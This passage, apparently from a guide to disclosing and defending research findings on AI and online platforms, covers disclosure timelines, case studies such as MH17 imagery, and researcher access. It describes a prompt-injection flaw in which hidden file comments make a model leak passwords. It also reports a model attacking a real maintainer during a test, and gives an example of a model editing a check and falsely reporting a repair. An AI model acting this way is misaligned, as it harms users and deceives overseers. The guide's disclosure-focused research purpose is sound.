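| Type of flaw (required) | Instructions hidden in a file override the user's |
| Description (required) | The model copies passwords into a public log |
| Impact (required) | Loss of private data |
| Time (required) | 11 January 2027 |
| Steps to reproduce | The comment, settings and test files |
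| Statistics | 31 of 50 rewordings worked on Heron 3, and 22 of 50 on Plover 2 |
| Disclosure plan | Publication on 4 March; both developers will receive the report |

The disclosure plan helps recipients decide what to handle first, but only two of the 12 older systems included a question about it. FLARE-AI then suggests recipients based on the researcher's answers. She can choose among them or download the report and send it herself. If she picks CERT/CC, its experts review the report and may arrange disclosure with other affected companies.

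It is too early to tell whether this gets flaws fixed sooner. Security researchers tried prototypes by reporting real flaws they had found earlier, and their complaints led to improvements such as an "unknown" option, but Longpre and colleagues leave the effect on reporting rates and response times to future research. In an earlier pilot at the DEF CON 32 hacking conference, hundreds of participants submitted statistical evidence of flaws in a model, and an independent panel settled disputes. The pilot showed that such a process can work at a large event, but there is no such panel when a company receives an unwelcome report by email.

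Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026), in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*, estimate that reporting a flaw to a dozen organisations separately could take a day or more. Their reporting system, FLARE-AI, launched in July as a demo that delivered reports to only a few organisations. For now, a researcher who uses it should also write to each developer directly and keep the acknowledgements.

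### What to withhold, and how to say so

Bommasani and colleagues think researchers can usually publish the general nature of a risk, especially if other models have already shown it, but should warn those who can fix a specific weakness before publishing its details. The wording of a jailbreak loses most of its value to attackers once the jailbreak stops working. Instructions for a chemical weapon, however, are just as harmful after the model stops giving them, so a researcher should never publish them.

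Readers need to know that something is missing and how much depends on it. For the hidden comment, she could write:

> We have withheld the comment and its 50 rewordings because anyone could paste them into a file and steal passwords. Two outside reviewers have the full set and repeated our test on both models. Other readers can't check our success rates without the full set. We will decide by 17 April whether to publish the wording, and will explain our decision.

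METR told readers that OpenAI's cuts to the Hugging Face report had removed nothing important to its conclusions, as MINT Research's *Agent Risks and Oversight* (2026) recounts.

She can also announce early that a report exists. Willis (2025) described a Project Zero trial in which the team publishes the company, product, report date and deadline within about a week of reporting a flaw. This makes it harder for a company to deny later that it was notified.

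### From discovery to publication

The researcher takes the 45-day interval for the hidden comment from CERT/CC and the other intervals from Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*. Neither policy binds her or the two companies.

| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 11 January 2027 | She finds the flaw in Heron 3 and reproduces it in Plover 2 |
| 12–17 January | A colleague looks for other explanations and repeats the tests from his own account |
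| 18 January | She reports the flaw to both developers and sets publication for 4 March |
| 20 January | Heron's developer confirms the flaw; Plover's sends an automatic reply |
| 25 January | She announces that she has reported a flaw in both models, without describing it |
| 2 February | After 15 days without a real answer, she writes to Plover's developer again and asks CERT/CC for help |
| 26 February | Heron's developer has a partial fix, which cuts the working rewordings from 31 to 3, and asks for another month. She gives both companies 14 days, until 18 March |
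| 9 March | She sends each developer the draft passages about its model and asks for comments within a week |
| 16 March | Heron's developer corrects a date and objects to the word "leak". She fixes the date and reports the objection. Plover's developer is still silent |
| 18 March | She publishes the finding without the wording |
| 17 April | She retests both models and decides whether to release the wording |

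She keeps one date for both companies because a report about Plover 2 could lead attackers to try the same trick on Heron 3. Waiting for Plover's developer would let it block publication by not replying. In CERT/CC's experience, companies that are hard to reach often become more responsive after somebody publishes a flaw or two without them. Her report should stick to what she knows: "Plover's developer did not answer our messages of 18 January, 2 February and 9 March. On 17 March, 21 of 50 rewordings still worked." If the rewordings still work in April, she should withhold their text, because releasing it would help attackers more than readers.

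Suppose instead that on 10 February a programmer posts that her passwords were stolen through a hidden comment. Secrecy now mainly keeps other users from protecting themselves. CERT/CC advises everyone involved to be ready to end secrecy immediately when there is evidence of an attack, and Anthropic aims for disclosure within seven days. The researcher should tell both developers that day and publish a warning as soon as she has checked the post. She can advise users to keep passwords away from both models when opening unfamiliar code, without revealing the comment.

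Harm can also continue without an attacker. If Heron 3 sometimes deleted its users' files by mistake, publishing that would not help anyone cause harm, and more people would lose their work with each week of delay. Giving the company a day or two to reply before publication would be enough.

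## Answering a challenge to a published finding

Once a finding is public, the company and other critics may spot faults that the researcher and her reviewer missed. They may object to the data, the method, the interpretation or the researcher's motives, and they often mix all of these in one angry post. The researcher should separate the objections, because a corrupted file, a bad grading rule and a rumour about money need different answers.

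### Sorting the objections

Suppose the researcher who tested Heron 3 publishes her report and four complaints arrive in the first week.

| What the challenge concerns | Example | What she should do |
|---|---|---|
| Data | "Another model wrote some of these transcripts" | Check the saved logs and hashes, let the critic see them, and drop any attempt that fails the check |
| Method | "Your script counts harmless changes as edits" | Fix the script, apply it to every attempt, and report the new count |
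| Interpretation | "Forty toy programs tell us nothing about real work" | Compare the complaint with what she actually claimed, then narrow the claim or look for evidence that would separate the two readings |
| Motives | "A rival company is behind this" | State her funding and interests once, and point to the evidence that readers can check for themselves |

Before checking anything, the evaluator should put each objection into words that the objector accepts and work out what she would expect to see if it were right. Dutch investigators did this with rival explanations of the MH17 crash, even after they had strong evidence of a Buk missile. If a bomb had exploded on board, they would have expected soot on the inside of the wreckage and holes pointing outwards. The Dutch Public Prosecution Service (2020) told the court that the soot was on the outside and the holes pointed inwards.

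Any correction has to cover all 120 attempts. If she rechecks only the 14 that counted against Heron 3, her number can only fall, even though the same script may have missed cases among the other 106.

Whether an objection is correct doesn't depend on the motives of the critic or the evaluator. Some of the soundest criticism of Bellingcat's work on MH17 reached the public through Russian state media, and Bellingcat would have done better to accept it.

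### Russia's satellite images

On 21 July 2014, four days after the crash, Russia's Ministry of Defence released six satellite images to argue that Ukrainian launchers had been in position to hit the aircraft. The District Court of The Hague later found instead that the missile came from a field near Pervomaiskyi. Two of the images showed a Ukrainian base north of Donetsk, with a launcher in the yard on 14 July but not on 17 July. Another showed two launchers in a field near Zaroshchenske on 17 July.

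Bellingcat's *Forensic Analysis of Satellite Images Released by the Russian Ministry of Defense*, published in May 2015, used two very different methods to test these images. One was to compare them with dated pictures on Google Earth, which anybody with the program could repeat. A vehicle at the base was leaking liquid, probably oil. Google's picture from 30 May showed no pool beside it, and the one from 19 June showed a large pool. The ministry's two images showed smaller pools, so they probably dated from the first half of June or a little later. The vegetation suggested the same weeks.

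The other method was error-level analysis. A JPEG loses a little detail each time it is saved. An analyst saves the picture again and maps how much each part changes. A patch pasted in from another file may change by a different amount from its surroundings. At the base, the cloud on the right changed differently from the ground next to it. Bellingcat found no such difference in a Google Earth picture of a similar cloud, and concluded that somebody had very probably added clouds to the ministry's image.

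However, a plain white cloud can also change differently from a patterned field in an honest picture, or in one that somebody has only brightened, labelled or saved several times. Suppose that 90% of pictures with a fake cloud show such a difference, but so do 60% of pictures with only innocent edits. If the probability of a fake cloud was 50% beforehand, finding the difference raises it to only 60%. Bellingcat had just one comparison picture, so it could not know the real percentages.

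In its full report, Bellingcat wrote that its analysis "clearly and undoubtedly" showed that the images had been falsely dated and digitally modified. In a short public summary, it added that somebody had removed a launcher from one image and added launchers to another. It also dated the images to June, although the full report had shown only that the picture of the field was older than 15 July. The German broadcaster DW reported the dating argument and the error level analysis together, so its audience had little reason to trust one more than the other.

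Image specialists objected within days. Jens Kriese, a German forensics expert, told Der Spiegel that error-level analysis was subjective and compared Bellingcat's use of it to reading tea leaves. He also said, in remarks from the interview repeated by the Russian state outlet Sputnik (2015), that traces of Photoshop in the files proved nothing, because the ministry had needed some program to prepare its slides. Neal Krawetz, who created the FotoForensics website that Bellingcat used for its analysis, called the report an example of how not to analyse images and blamed the analysts, not the tool. A forensic examiner named Wood, in a report reposted on the German site Telepolis, rejected Bellingcat's reasoning and its reliance on Google's dates, but did not say whether the images were fake.

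The complaint about Google's dates concerned data, so somebody could check it. Bellingcat's readers donated the money to buy a satellite picture of the base from the company DigitalGlobe, taken on 17 July within 36 minutes of the time on the ministry's version. Bellingcat's *Comparison of Digital Globe 17 July Satellite Imagery* (2015) lists five differences from the ministry's images. The DigitalGlobe picture showed the launcher still in the yard, other vehicles in different places, and plough marks in a nearby field. It did not show a patch of vegetation or the worn areas of grass that appeared in the ministry's images.

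Outsiders then checked the new picture as well. In *Bellingcat Analysis of Satellite Imagery Used In Russian Claims Against Ukraine*, a discussion on the forum Metabunk, one user compared the clouds in DigitalGlobe's catalogue image with an image taken about four minutes later by another satellite, Terra. The clouds matched, which confirmed the date of the catalogue image. The user added that nobody had yet shown that the cropped pictures of the base came from that image.

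This was a good answer to the challenge, and it didn't use error levels. But Bellingcat didn't withdraw its earlier claims about editing. It also concluded from the new picture that the ministry couldn't have made an honest mistake, because the ministry had insisted that its dates were accurate. That doesn't follow, since people can also insist on dates they have got wrong.

The argument about editing continued for another year. In *Bellingcat says Russia used ‘fake evidence’ to point finger at Kyiv*, Balmforth (2016) reported that Bellingcat had invited Jeffrey Lewis, an arms control researcher, to examine the images with a more advanced program called Tungstène. Dill, Lewis and colleagues (2016) ran filters for compression, noise and copied areas on two of the ministry's slides. They judged that somebody had almost certainly altered or added the left-hand cloud in the picture of the base,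 and had probably altered the right-hand one. In the picture of the field, the noise around the launchers looked more like the noise in the added labels than the noise in the ground.

Dill and colleagues left open whether somebody had sharpened the launchers to make them easier to see or pasted them in from another picture. They described their results filter by filter so that other users of the program could repeat the work, and they asked Russia to give the original images to the official investigators. Higgins was less careful. He told Balmforth that the editing included "the addition of clouds and Buk missile launchers", though the launchers might only have been sharpened.

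Parry's *‘Fraud’ Alleged in NYT’s MH-17 Report* reports that Krawetz called the new report "outright fraud". Krawetz objected that the researchers had put the same poor files through different software and reached the same conclusions. Parry also quoted Tungstène's designer, who had warned that an anomaly may come from the way somebody saved a file. These points count against any firm claim that launchers were added. They don't establish fraud, since Dill and colleagues had complained about the poor files and mentioned the innocent explanation for the launchers. Parry favoured a theory that people on the Ukrainian side shot down the plane, which conflicts with the court's findings, but the designer's warning is still correct.

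Lewis's group should have mentioned in its post that Bellingcat had invited him, but the invitation didn't make the reanalysis worthless. The larger problem was that both teams relied on the same low-quality images, so their agreement was not independent corroboration.

Langbroek (2016), who tracks satellites, thought people should take the forensic critics seriously, but he agreed with Bellingcat about the dates because the vehicles in the image labelled 14 July stood where they had stood before 2 July. He tested the picture of the field by working out which Russian satellite could have taken it at the stated time, rather than by looking for traces of editing. Only one fitted, and it never rose more than 57.5 degrees above the horizon as seen from that field. A picture taken from that angle should show part of the launchers' sides, but this one seemed to have been taken from directly overhead.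 The shadows also seemed slightly wrong.

When people on Twitter suggested the satellite might have taken the picture slightly earlier, he modelled that too, at about 45 degrees, and again found no match. He warned that the launchers were only a few pixels wide and that he was not a professional photo interpreter.

The original satellite images could have settled the matter. According to the Dutch Public Prosecution Service's *Investigation of satellite data*, Russia supplied only low-resolution copies and said in March 2020 that it had not kept the imagery of Zaroshchenske. Promote Ukraine reported that a prosecutor told the court about "inexplicable differences" between the Russian images and those from other sources, but in its headline it credited the court with rejecting Russia's account, more than two years before the judges gave their verdict. A researcher who answers a critic by citing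 an authority should check that the authority has already reached a decision.

She can test whether a conclusion survives a bad method by removing the disputed argument and checking what the rest supports. Without error-level analysis, the evidence that the ministry misdated its images of the base is just as strong. The claim that somebody added clouds rests mostly on the Tungstène analysis of poor files. The claim that somebody inserted launchers into the field has some support from Langbroek's geometry, but nobody has publicly proved it beyond reasonable doubt. The judges held that Russia had, in the words of a Dutch police summary, "presented falsified evidence on multiple occasions". That finding doesn't show that error-level analysis is reliable, since the method could just as easily have made an unaltered picture look suspicious.

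### The explosion at al-Ahli hospital

On 17 October 2023 an explosion killed many people sheltering in the grounds of al-Ahli hospital in Gaza City. Gaza's Hamas-controlled health ministry blamed an Israeli air strike and put the dead at 471. Israel said the armed group Palestinian Islamic Jihad had caused the explosion by firing a rocket at Israel that fell short. American intelligence agencies estimated 100 to 300 deaths.

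Investigators with good records studied the same few pictures and sounds and disagreed.

| Evidence | What it could show | What it left open |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the crater and the damage | The crater was only about a metre across and the nearby buildings were still standing, which counts strongly against a large bomb dropped from an aircraft | Whether the weapon was a failed rocket or a smaller munition, and who fired it |
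| Marks around the crater | The research group Forensic Architecture saw fragment marks to the south-west and a shallow channel from the north-east, and inferred that the weapon came from the north-east, contrary to Israel's account | How reliable such a reading is when it comes from photographs and nobody has measured the site |
| Al Jazeera's live broadcast | A light climbed and burst in the sky shortly before the explosion. The Associated Press and CNN took it for a rocket from Gaza breaking up | What hit the hospital, once other footage placed the light elsewhere |
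| Secret intelligence | American and French officials thought a Palestinian rocket the likeliest cause | Whether outsiders would agree if they saw the material |

The New York Times compared the broadcast with footage from other cameras. It concluded that the object had come from Israel and had burst about two miles from the hospital, so it probably had nothing to do with the explosion. This removed a popular argument that a failed rocket had caused the explosion. The newspaper noted that a different failed rocket could still have been responsible, and it did not name a cause.

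The day after the explosion, Bellingcat matched photographs of a possible crater to the hospital's car park. It limited itself to what it could show and did not say who was responsible. In November 2023, Human Rights Watch concluded that the evidence pointed to a rocket-propelled munition of a kind Palestinian groups commonly used, and called for a full investigation. Forensic Architecture disputed the failed-rocket account again in 2024, arguing that the rockets visible in the salvo Israel blamed had already burned their fuel, which would make the large fireball hard to explain.

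Fragments of the weapon would probably have settled much of this dispute, but Hamas controlled the site and never produced any. Original radar records might also have helped. When decisive evidence is missing and both sides can say what it would be, a researcher should leave the dispute open and state what she can rule out. Here she could write that a large air-dropped bomb is unlikely, that most published assessments favour a failed Palestinian rocket, and that the public evidence does not establish who fired the weapon. Counting the assessments on each side wouldn't support a stronger conclusion, since most investigators used the same material.

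Many news organisations had to revise their first reports. On 23 October The New York Times published an editors' note admitting that its early coverage had relied too much on claims by Hamas and had not made clear that nobody could yet verify them. The newspaper could correct this without knowing what caused the explosion, because the fault was in how it had presented the claims.

### Apple's unsolvable puzzles

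AI researchers had an argument of this kind in June 2025, when a team at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025). The team tested reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer, on four kinds of puzzle that could be made steadily harder. Ordinary models did as well or better on the easiest puzzles and reasoning models did better on harder ones, but both scored zero once the puzzles passed a certain size. Just before that point, the reasoning models began to write less, even though they had room for more. Many readers took this as proof that the models did not really reason.

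Critics soon found that some of the puzzles had no solution. In the river-crossing puzzle, pairs of people have to cross in a boat, and nobody may be left with another person's partner unless their own partner is there too. With a three-seat boat, the puzzle can be solved for at most five pairs. The Apple team used a three-seat boat for six or more pairs and counted every attempt at these versions as a failure. Running a simple search program on each puzzle before the test would have revealed this error in the data.

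Another objection concerned the limit on answer length. In the Tower of Hanoi, a player moves a stack of disks one at a time between three pegs and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. A stack of *n* disks takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, and the models had to list every move within a limit of about 64,000 tokens. If each move takes ten tokens, the 8,191 moves for 13 disks take about 82,000 tokens, so no model could have written the full answer. But the models were already failing at eight to ten disks. Ten disks need 1,023 moves, or about 10,000 tokens, which leaves plenty of space for reasoning. The limit therefore explains the failures on the largest stacks but not those at eight to ten disks.

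The interpretation was harder to settle. The test counted an answer as correct only if every move was right. A model that gets 99% of its moves right has about an 8% chance of completing the 255 moves for eight disks without an error, and almost no chance of completing 1,023. A constant error rate can therefore look like a sudden collapse. But models still failed when the researchers gave them the method for solving the Tower of Hanoi, so difficulty in discovering the method can't have been the whole problem.

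The best-known reply, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, listed Anthropic's Claude Opus and a human, Alex Lawsen, as its authors. It reported that models could write a short program to solve the 15-disk puzzle when asked for one. This is evidence that they knew the method, but not that they could carry out thousands of steps without a mistake. Lawsen later said that he had meant the reply as a joke and that it contained errors. Some people then treated the whole challenge as refuted, but it was correct that six pairs can't cross the river in that boat.

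Dellibarda Varela and colleagues (2025) made more progress by rerunning the disputed tests. In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, they used only solvable river crossings, and models solved some with more than 100 pairs. For the Tower of Hanoi, they let models work in smaller stages so that the length of the answer mattered less, but the models still had difficulty at around eight disks. Apple's claim about large river crossings was wrong, while its claim about the Tower of Hanoi held for models of that period. Neither result shows whether those models "really" reasoned, and neither should be used as evidence about the much stronger models of late 2026.

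### What a rerun can settle

A rerun is most useful when the researcher changes one thing that critics think explains the result. In July 2026, during a hacking test at the AI Security Institute, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. One innocent explanation was that the model mistook the maintainer for part of the exercise.

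*Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports that the institute replayed the scenario and told the model that its target was a real, unrelated person. If the innocent explanation had been right, the model should have attacked less often, but it didn't. When the institute asked it separately, the model often said that such an attack would be harmful. The replay is strong evidence against the innocent explanation, although the model may not have believed what it was told. Newer Claude models attacked less often in the same scenario, but they also said more often that they were being tested, so awareness of the test may explain some or all of the drop.

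Sometimes conditions have changed so much that no one can answer the original question by rerunning the study. In 2025 METR ran a trial with 16 experienced programmers, who completed 246 tasks in open-source projects they knew well. For each task, METR decided at random whether the programmers could use AI. Before the trial, the programmers expected AI to reduce their working time by 24%, and afterwards they estimated the reduction at 20%. They actually took 19% longer when they could use AI, with an interval from 2% to 39% longer.

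Critics pointed out that the group was small, that few of the programmers had much experience with the main AI tool, and that newer models would soon replace the ones in the trial. These objections were mostly about how to interpret the result, and METR had anticipated them, writing that the result was not evidence that AI fails to speed up most programmers. The criticism undermined the headlines saying that AI slows programmers down, but not METR's narrower claim about these programmers, working on these projects with the tools of early 2025.

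METR began a larger study in August 2025, with 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks. Tasks took an estimated 18% less time with AI for programmers who had taken part in the first trial, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. The estimate for new recruits was 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. In February 2026 METR explained why it didn't trust these figures, so they don't show that the first result was reversed.

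By then, many programmers disliked working without AI. Some refused to join the study, and between 30% and 50% of those who joined said they had held back some tasks to avoid the risk of having to do them without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which may have made people less willing to work without it. Time was also harder to measure, because a programmer could start several AI agents and do something else while they ran.

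An invented example shows how much held-back tasks can matter. A programmer has ten tasks that would each take two hours without AI. AI would halve the time for five of them and make no difference to the other five, saving her 5 hours out of 20, or 25%. If she keeps four of the tasks that AI helps with out of the study, the remaining six would take 12 hours without AI and 11 with it. The study would then find a saving of only about 8%, even if it timed every task perfectly.

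METR thought AI had probably helped programmers more in early 2026 than a year earlier, but considered its data very weak evidence of how much more. It published the estimates with its reasons for doubting them and began to redesign the study. Recruiting more programmers in the same way would have made the estimates more precise without removing the bias.

### Correcting in public

If an objection turns out to be right, the researcher should say so where readers of the original will see it. If the researcher edits the original quietly, people who saved or quoted the first version can't know that it was wrong, and even an honest change looks suspicious when somebody discovers it. Langbroek marked and dated his additions, so readers can see what he first wrote and what changed his mind. One addition notes that he had confused the owner of a blog with the person who wrote a report on it.

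A correction also has to reach the summary, the headline and any posts that repeated the claim, because more people read these than the full report. Bellingcat's stronger evidence about the ministry's dates did little for people who had read only the summary, which made confident statements about editing. If the main claim fails, the researcher should clearly label the report as withdrawn but leave it online. She should also publish the checks she ran on objections that failed, so that the next person to raise one can find the answer.

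Suppose a reader of the Heron 3 report notices something odd in one of the published transcripts. The model opened a check and saved it without changing anything, but the text editor in the scaffold altered the line endings, and the grading script counted this as an edit. The researcher's earlier test with a dummy program had missed the fault because the dummy never opened the checks. She could publish this notice at the top of the report:

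> Correction, 2 February 2027. In our report of 16 November 2026, we said that Heron 3 edited an automatic check against instructions and then reported a repair in 14 of 120 attempts. The correct number is 12. In the other two attempts, our text editor changed the file. A reader found one of these errors, and we found the second by searching all 120 attempts for the same fault. The rate under these test conditions is probably between 5% and 19%, not between 6% and 21% as we wrote. Without the program that had no honest solution, the count is 9 of 117 attempts, not 11. We fixed the editor and repeated the full test on 28 January with the same model version. Heron 3 edited a check and reported a repair in 13 of 120 attempts, so our main conclusion has not changed. The developer also objects that our tasks do not resemble ordinary programming work. We have not tested this, and we made no claim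 about ordinary work in the report. We have corrected the headline and summary, and have written to the developer and to three news sites that used the old figure. The original report is still available, with the errors marked.

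## Working when a company restricts access

The researcher could repeat her Heron 3 test in January because she still had an account and the developer still offered the same version. Instead of answering a finding it dislikes, a company can suspend the researcher's account, change its terms, raise its prices, close the tool she used or delete the material she was studying. Social media companies did all of these things between 2017 and 2024, sometimes for ordinary business reasons. Some of the affected research survived because somebody had made copies.

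### War videos that disappeared

In 2017 YouTube began using machine learning to find and remove extremist videos. Kayyali (2022), in *Digital Memory, Evidence, and Social Media*, recalls that videos from Syria then started to disappear extremely quickly. The software could not reliably distinguish Islamic State propaganda from a resident's footage of an air raid. By 2019 YouTube had removed more than 200,000 videos of Syrian government bombings, according to an archivist cited in Columbia Journalism Review's *YouTube takedowns are making it hard to document war crimes* (2019). YouTube had also taken down the accounts of groups documenting the war.

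Mnemonic's Syrian Archive had been copying such videos since 2014. Human Rights Watch's *Video Unavailable* reports that by June 2020, 361,061 of the 1,748,358 YouTube videos in the archive, or 21%, were no longer online, though users had deleted some of these themselves. Mnemonic could measure the loss by comparing its copies with what was still online. It also helped people get 650,357 items reinstated on social media.

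Archivists can't count the videos that nobody copied. In the first three months of 2020, YouTube removed about 6.1 million videos of all kinds. Automated systems flagged 93.4% of them, and YouTube took down about half of those before any user had watched them. Most probably had nothing to do with war, but outsiders can't check what they showed.

Experienced investigators lost material too. When lawyers in cases about MH17 asked Bellingcat for its evidence, Higgins found that much of it had gone offline, and the team spent a long time looking for other copies. In July 2019 a Bellingcat investigator found an unusually clear video of an air strike in Yemen. It had been on YouTube for years, but the next day it was gone. He later learned that Mnemonic's Yemeni Archive had saved it.

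Sometimes the party under investigation deletes its own material. In 2015 the American-led coalition in Iraq posted a video of an air strike on what it called a car-bomb factory. Bassim Razzo, an Iraqi man, recognised the buildings as his home and his brother's, where the strike had killed four members of his family. After a journalist contacted the coalition about the video, the coalition removed it, but she and her colleague had kept a copy. Researchers should likewise save all relevant material before asking a company for comment.

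### Facebook and the Ad Observatory

Researchers at New York University (NYU) wanted to know how advertisers chose who would see political ads on Facebook. Facebook's public Ad Library showed the ads but not this targeting, so about 16,000 volunteers installed Ad Observer, a browser extension that copied the ads they saw and the targeting information attached to them. Edelson (2021) told Congress in *Testimony of Laura Edelson* that this data had revealed more than 100,000 ads missing from Facebook's archive of political ads.

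In October 2020 Facebook told the team to switch off the extension and delete the data. On 3 August 2021 it disabled the researchers' accounts. Clark (2021) gave the company's reasons in *Research Cannot Be the Justification for Compromising People's Privacy*. He wrote that the extension evaded Facebook's detection systems and collected data about people who had not agreed to it. Facebook had also offered the team a more complete set of targeting data from the 2020 elections, which the team had declined. Edelson answered that these people were advertisers, whose names and pages are public, and that Mozilla's security engineers had reviewed the extension and found no privacy concerns.

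Clark also cited a privacy order from the US Federal Trade Commission. Levine, the agency's acting head of consumer protection, wrote to Mark Zuckerberg that the order allowed exceptions for good-faith research. He added that Facebook had since acknowledged the order did not require the company's action.

The suspension didn't stop the extension, which ran in the volunteers' browsers and did not need the researchers' accounts. But it cut the team off from the Ad Library and from CrowdTangle, Meta's tool for tracking public posts. Edelson told The Markup (*Facebook vs. Independent Research*, 2021) that this shut down the team's public website, the Ad Observatory, as well as a private tool that civil society groups used to watch for misinformation. Other researchers who got their data from the team lost it too. Any danger to privacy therefore continued while unrelated research stopped. This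 is a good reason to doubt Facebook's explanation, though it doesn't prove that the company wanted to suppress the findings.

### Twitter's new prices and the end of CrowdTangle

Until 2023, academics could collect about 10 million tweets a month for free. Twitter then replaced free access with paid tiers. The cheapest cost $100 a month for 10,000 tweets, according to Nieman Lab. At that rate, collecting 10 million tweets would take more than 83 years and cost $100,000. The largest tiers cost between $42,000 and $210,000 a month.

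That September, the Coalition for Independent Technology Research surveyed 167 researchers at Reuters' request. Dang reported that the researchers had cancelled 30 projects, stalled on 47 and moved 27 to other platforms. Another 47 were continuing, some with little prospect of new data. One stalled project was about child safety. The survey went to the coalition's members and several academic mailing lists, so we can't infer from it what share of all Twitter research stopped. A former employee said the company had acted because it urgently needed money.

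Researchers could lose even data they had already copied. Techdirt's *Twitter Demands Academics Who Won't Pay $42k/Month Delete Any Twitter Data* (2023) reports that Twitter told researchers who would not sign the new contract that they had to "expunge all Twitter data stored and cached". Mnemonic could keep the public videos it had saved, but these researchers had received their data directly from the company, under its conditions. Anyone planning a study should find out before starting whether the provider can make them delete the data.

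Meta closed CrowdTangle on 14 August 2024, less than three months before the US presidential election. Journalists and researchers had used it to follow misinformation on Facebook and Instagram, and many of them protested (Ortutay, 2024). Meta said it wanted to focus on a newer tool, the Meta Content Library. Platformer's *How CrowdTangle predicted the future* reports that Nick Clegg, Meta's president of global affairs, called the new tool much more sophisticated. It included comments and short videos, which CrowdTangle had never offered.

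But the library has no real-time tracking, according to *The Future of Platform Research Depends on Collective Action* (Tech Policy Press). Applicants must also belong to an academic or nonprofit institution, as *Meta shutters tool used to fight disinformation despite outcry* (The Public's Radio) explains. A commercial newspaper or an unaffiliated volunteer could therefore lose access altogether, even if the new tool was better for a university.

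### What AI companies' terms forbid

People who test closed AI models depend even more on the company. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024), in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, point out that, unlike many social media posts, a model's answers are not public. Outside archives can't copy these conversations without access to them.

A review of seven AI companies' policies found that their terms of service commonly prohibited jailbreaks and attempts to produce harmful content, although a safety test may require both. These rules were meant to deter criminals, but they also let a company close a researcher's account, often without explanation or appeal, or even sue her.

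Longpre and colleagues knew of suspensions during public interest research at OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney. They describe only one case in detail, that of the artist Reid Southen, a co-author of the paper. He found that Midjourney's image generator had a "visual plagiarism problem", and the company repeatedly suspended his account. Such suspensions can cost hundreds of dollars in lost fees, and blocked credit cards and email addresses make it hard to open new accounts. Longpre and colleagues withheld most of the other cases to protect the researchers' identities, so readers can't tell how common such bans were or whether some were justified. They also say OpenAI often enforced its rules loosely.

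Fear of losing an account may prevent more research than bans do. In conversations, researchers described choosing milder topics, waiting for somebody else to go first, and sharing results only with close contacts. These conversations did not include people who had given up on safety research altogether.

More than 350 researchers and advocates signed a March 2024 open letter asking AI companies to protect independent testing, according to Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025).

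### Legal and technical safe harbors

The letter asked for two kinds of protection. A legal safe harbor is a company's promise not to sue researchers who follow stated good-faith rules. A technical safe harbor is a company's promise not to suspend or restrict their accounts for that research, and to restore access if it does so by mistake.

| What might happen | Does a legal safe harbor help? | Does a technical safe harbor help? |
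|---|---|---|
| The company threatens to sue over a breach of its terms | Yes | No |
| An automatic filter suspends the account | No | Yes, though the researcher may have to appeal |
| A prosecutor brings criminal charges | No, since the promise binds only the company | No |
| The developer raises its prices or retires the model | No | No |

Suppose Heron's developer suspends the researcher after 70 of her 120 attempts. If she has only a legal safe harbor, she is protected from a lawsuit but can't finish the test. She can still publish the 70 attempts and say why she stopped. Her partial results are easier to defend if she ran the programs in random order, because the first 70 attempts should then resemble the missing 50. She shouldn't claim that the company was punishing her unless she has evidence, because an automatic filter may have suspended her before any employee knew about the test.

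Technical safe harbors are harder to design because a researcher and a criminal may send the same prompt. Longpre and colleagues propose two solutions. Universities or nonprofits could vet researchers in advance, give them access and take responsibility for any misuse. Alternatively, companies could keep suspending suspicious accounts but offer a transparent appeal, ideally with independent reviewers. Vetting prevents interruptions but may favour people with connections to the chosen institutions. Appeals can be open to everyone, but a researcher may lose weeks waiting for a decision.

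In 2024 Meta and Anthropic reserved "sole discretion" to decide whether someone had acted in good faith, even for ordinary security research. A promise of protection on those terms offers little to someone whose findings have embarrassed the company.

### What has changed since the letter

After reading a draft of the proposal, OpenAI extended its legal protection to academic research on model safety, but the limits of that protection remained unclear. In February 2025, Stanford HAI still described none of the seven companies as offering comprehensive protection.

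In 2026 HackerOne, which runs programmes that reward people for reporting security flaws, introduced a voluntary framework, the Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor. CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research* reports that companies adopting it promise not to take legal action over good-faith AI research, and to support researchers if others bring claims against them. The framework covers safety problems and unexpected behaviour as well as conventional security flaws. But it binds only the companies that adopt it, and these promises mainly concern legal action, so a researcher should still ask in writing whether her work could get her account suspended.

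CyberScoop found that the leading AI companies controlled outside security research more tightly. OpenAI chose the members of its testing network and commissioned their work. Anthropic told researchers to do only what was needed to prove a flaw existed, and to coordinate with the company before disclosing it.

Researchers also asked the US government for help with copyright law. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act forbids people to bypass technical locks on copyrighted works, including software. Security researchers already had an exemption, and a new petition was for a similar one covering research on bias and other harmful behaviour in AI. In October 2024 the Librarian of Congress rejected the petition on the advice of the US Copyright Office. The Office considered the research important but wasn't convinced that Section 1201 was preventing it. The obstacles researchers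 had described came mostly from companies' control over accounts.

The decision didn't make AI testing illegal. Typing an unusual prompt may not count as bypassing a digital lock, though people who use other techniques still face some legal uncertainty. The Office was probably right about the larger obstacle, since a copyright exemption would not have stopped Midjourney from suspending Southen.

### Access under European rules

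The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI goes further than the American measures. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access to their most capable models. Charnock and colleagues complain that the code doesn't say what "appropriate" means in practice. They suggest that prompting alone may be enough to evaluate a minor update, while evaluating a model with a large jump in abilities may require access to its internal workings.

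The code also contains something close to both safe harbors. Signatories agree to give suitable independent evaluators free access to models already on the market, and not to retaliate legally or technically over their tests or publications. The evaluators must follow rules on privacy, public safety and disclosure. Normally a company can't use its disclosure procedure to delay publication by more than 30 business days. But the code is voluntary and each company publishes its own criteria for choosing evaluators, so an ordinary customer who tests a model without applying may not be covered.

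The EU's Digital Services Act legally requires the largest platforms to give qualified researchers access to public data. According to CAAD's *Meta sunsets Crowdtangle*, campaigners called this the "CrowdTangle provision" because Meta's tool had inspired it. In December 2025 the European Commission fined X, formerly Twitter, €120 million under the Act, partly for obstructing researchers' access to public data. The Act can therefore help researchers who study AI-generated images on X, but it gives them no general right to test the model that made the images.

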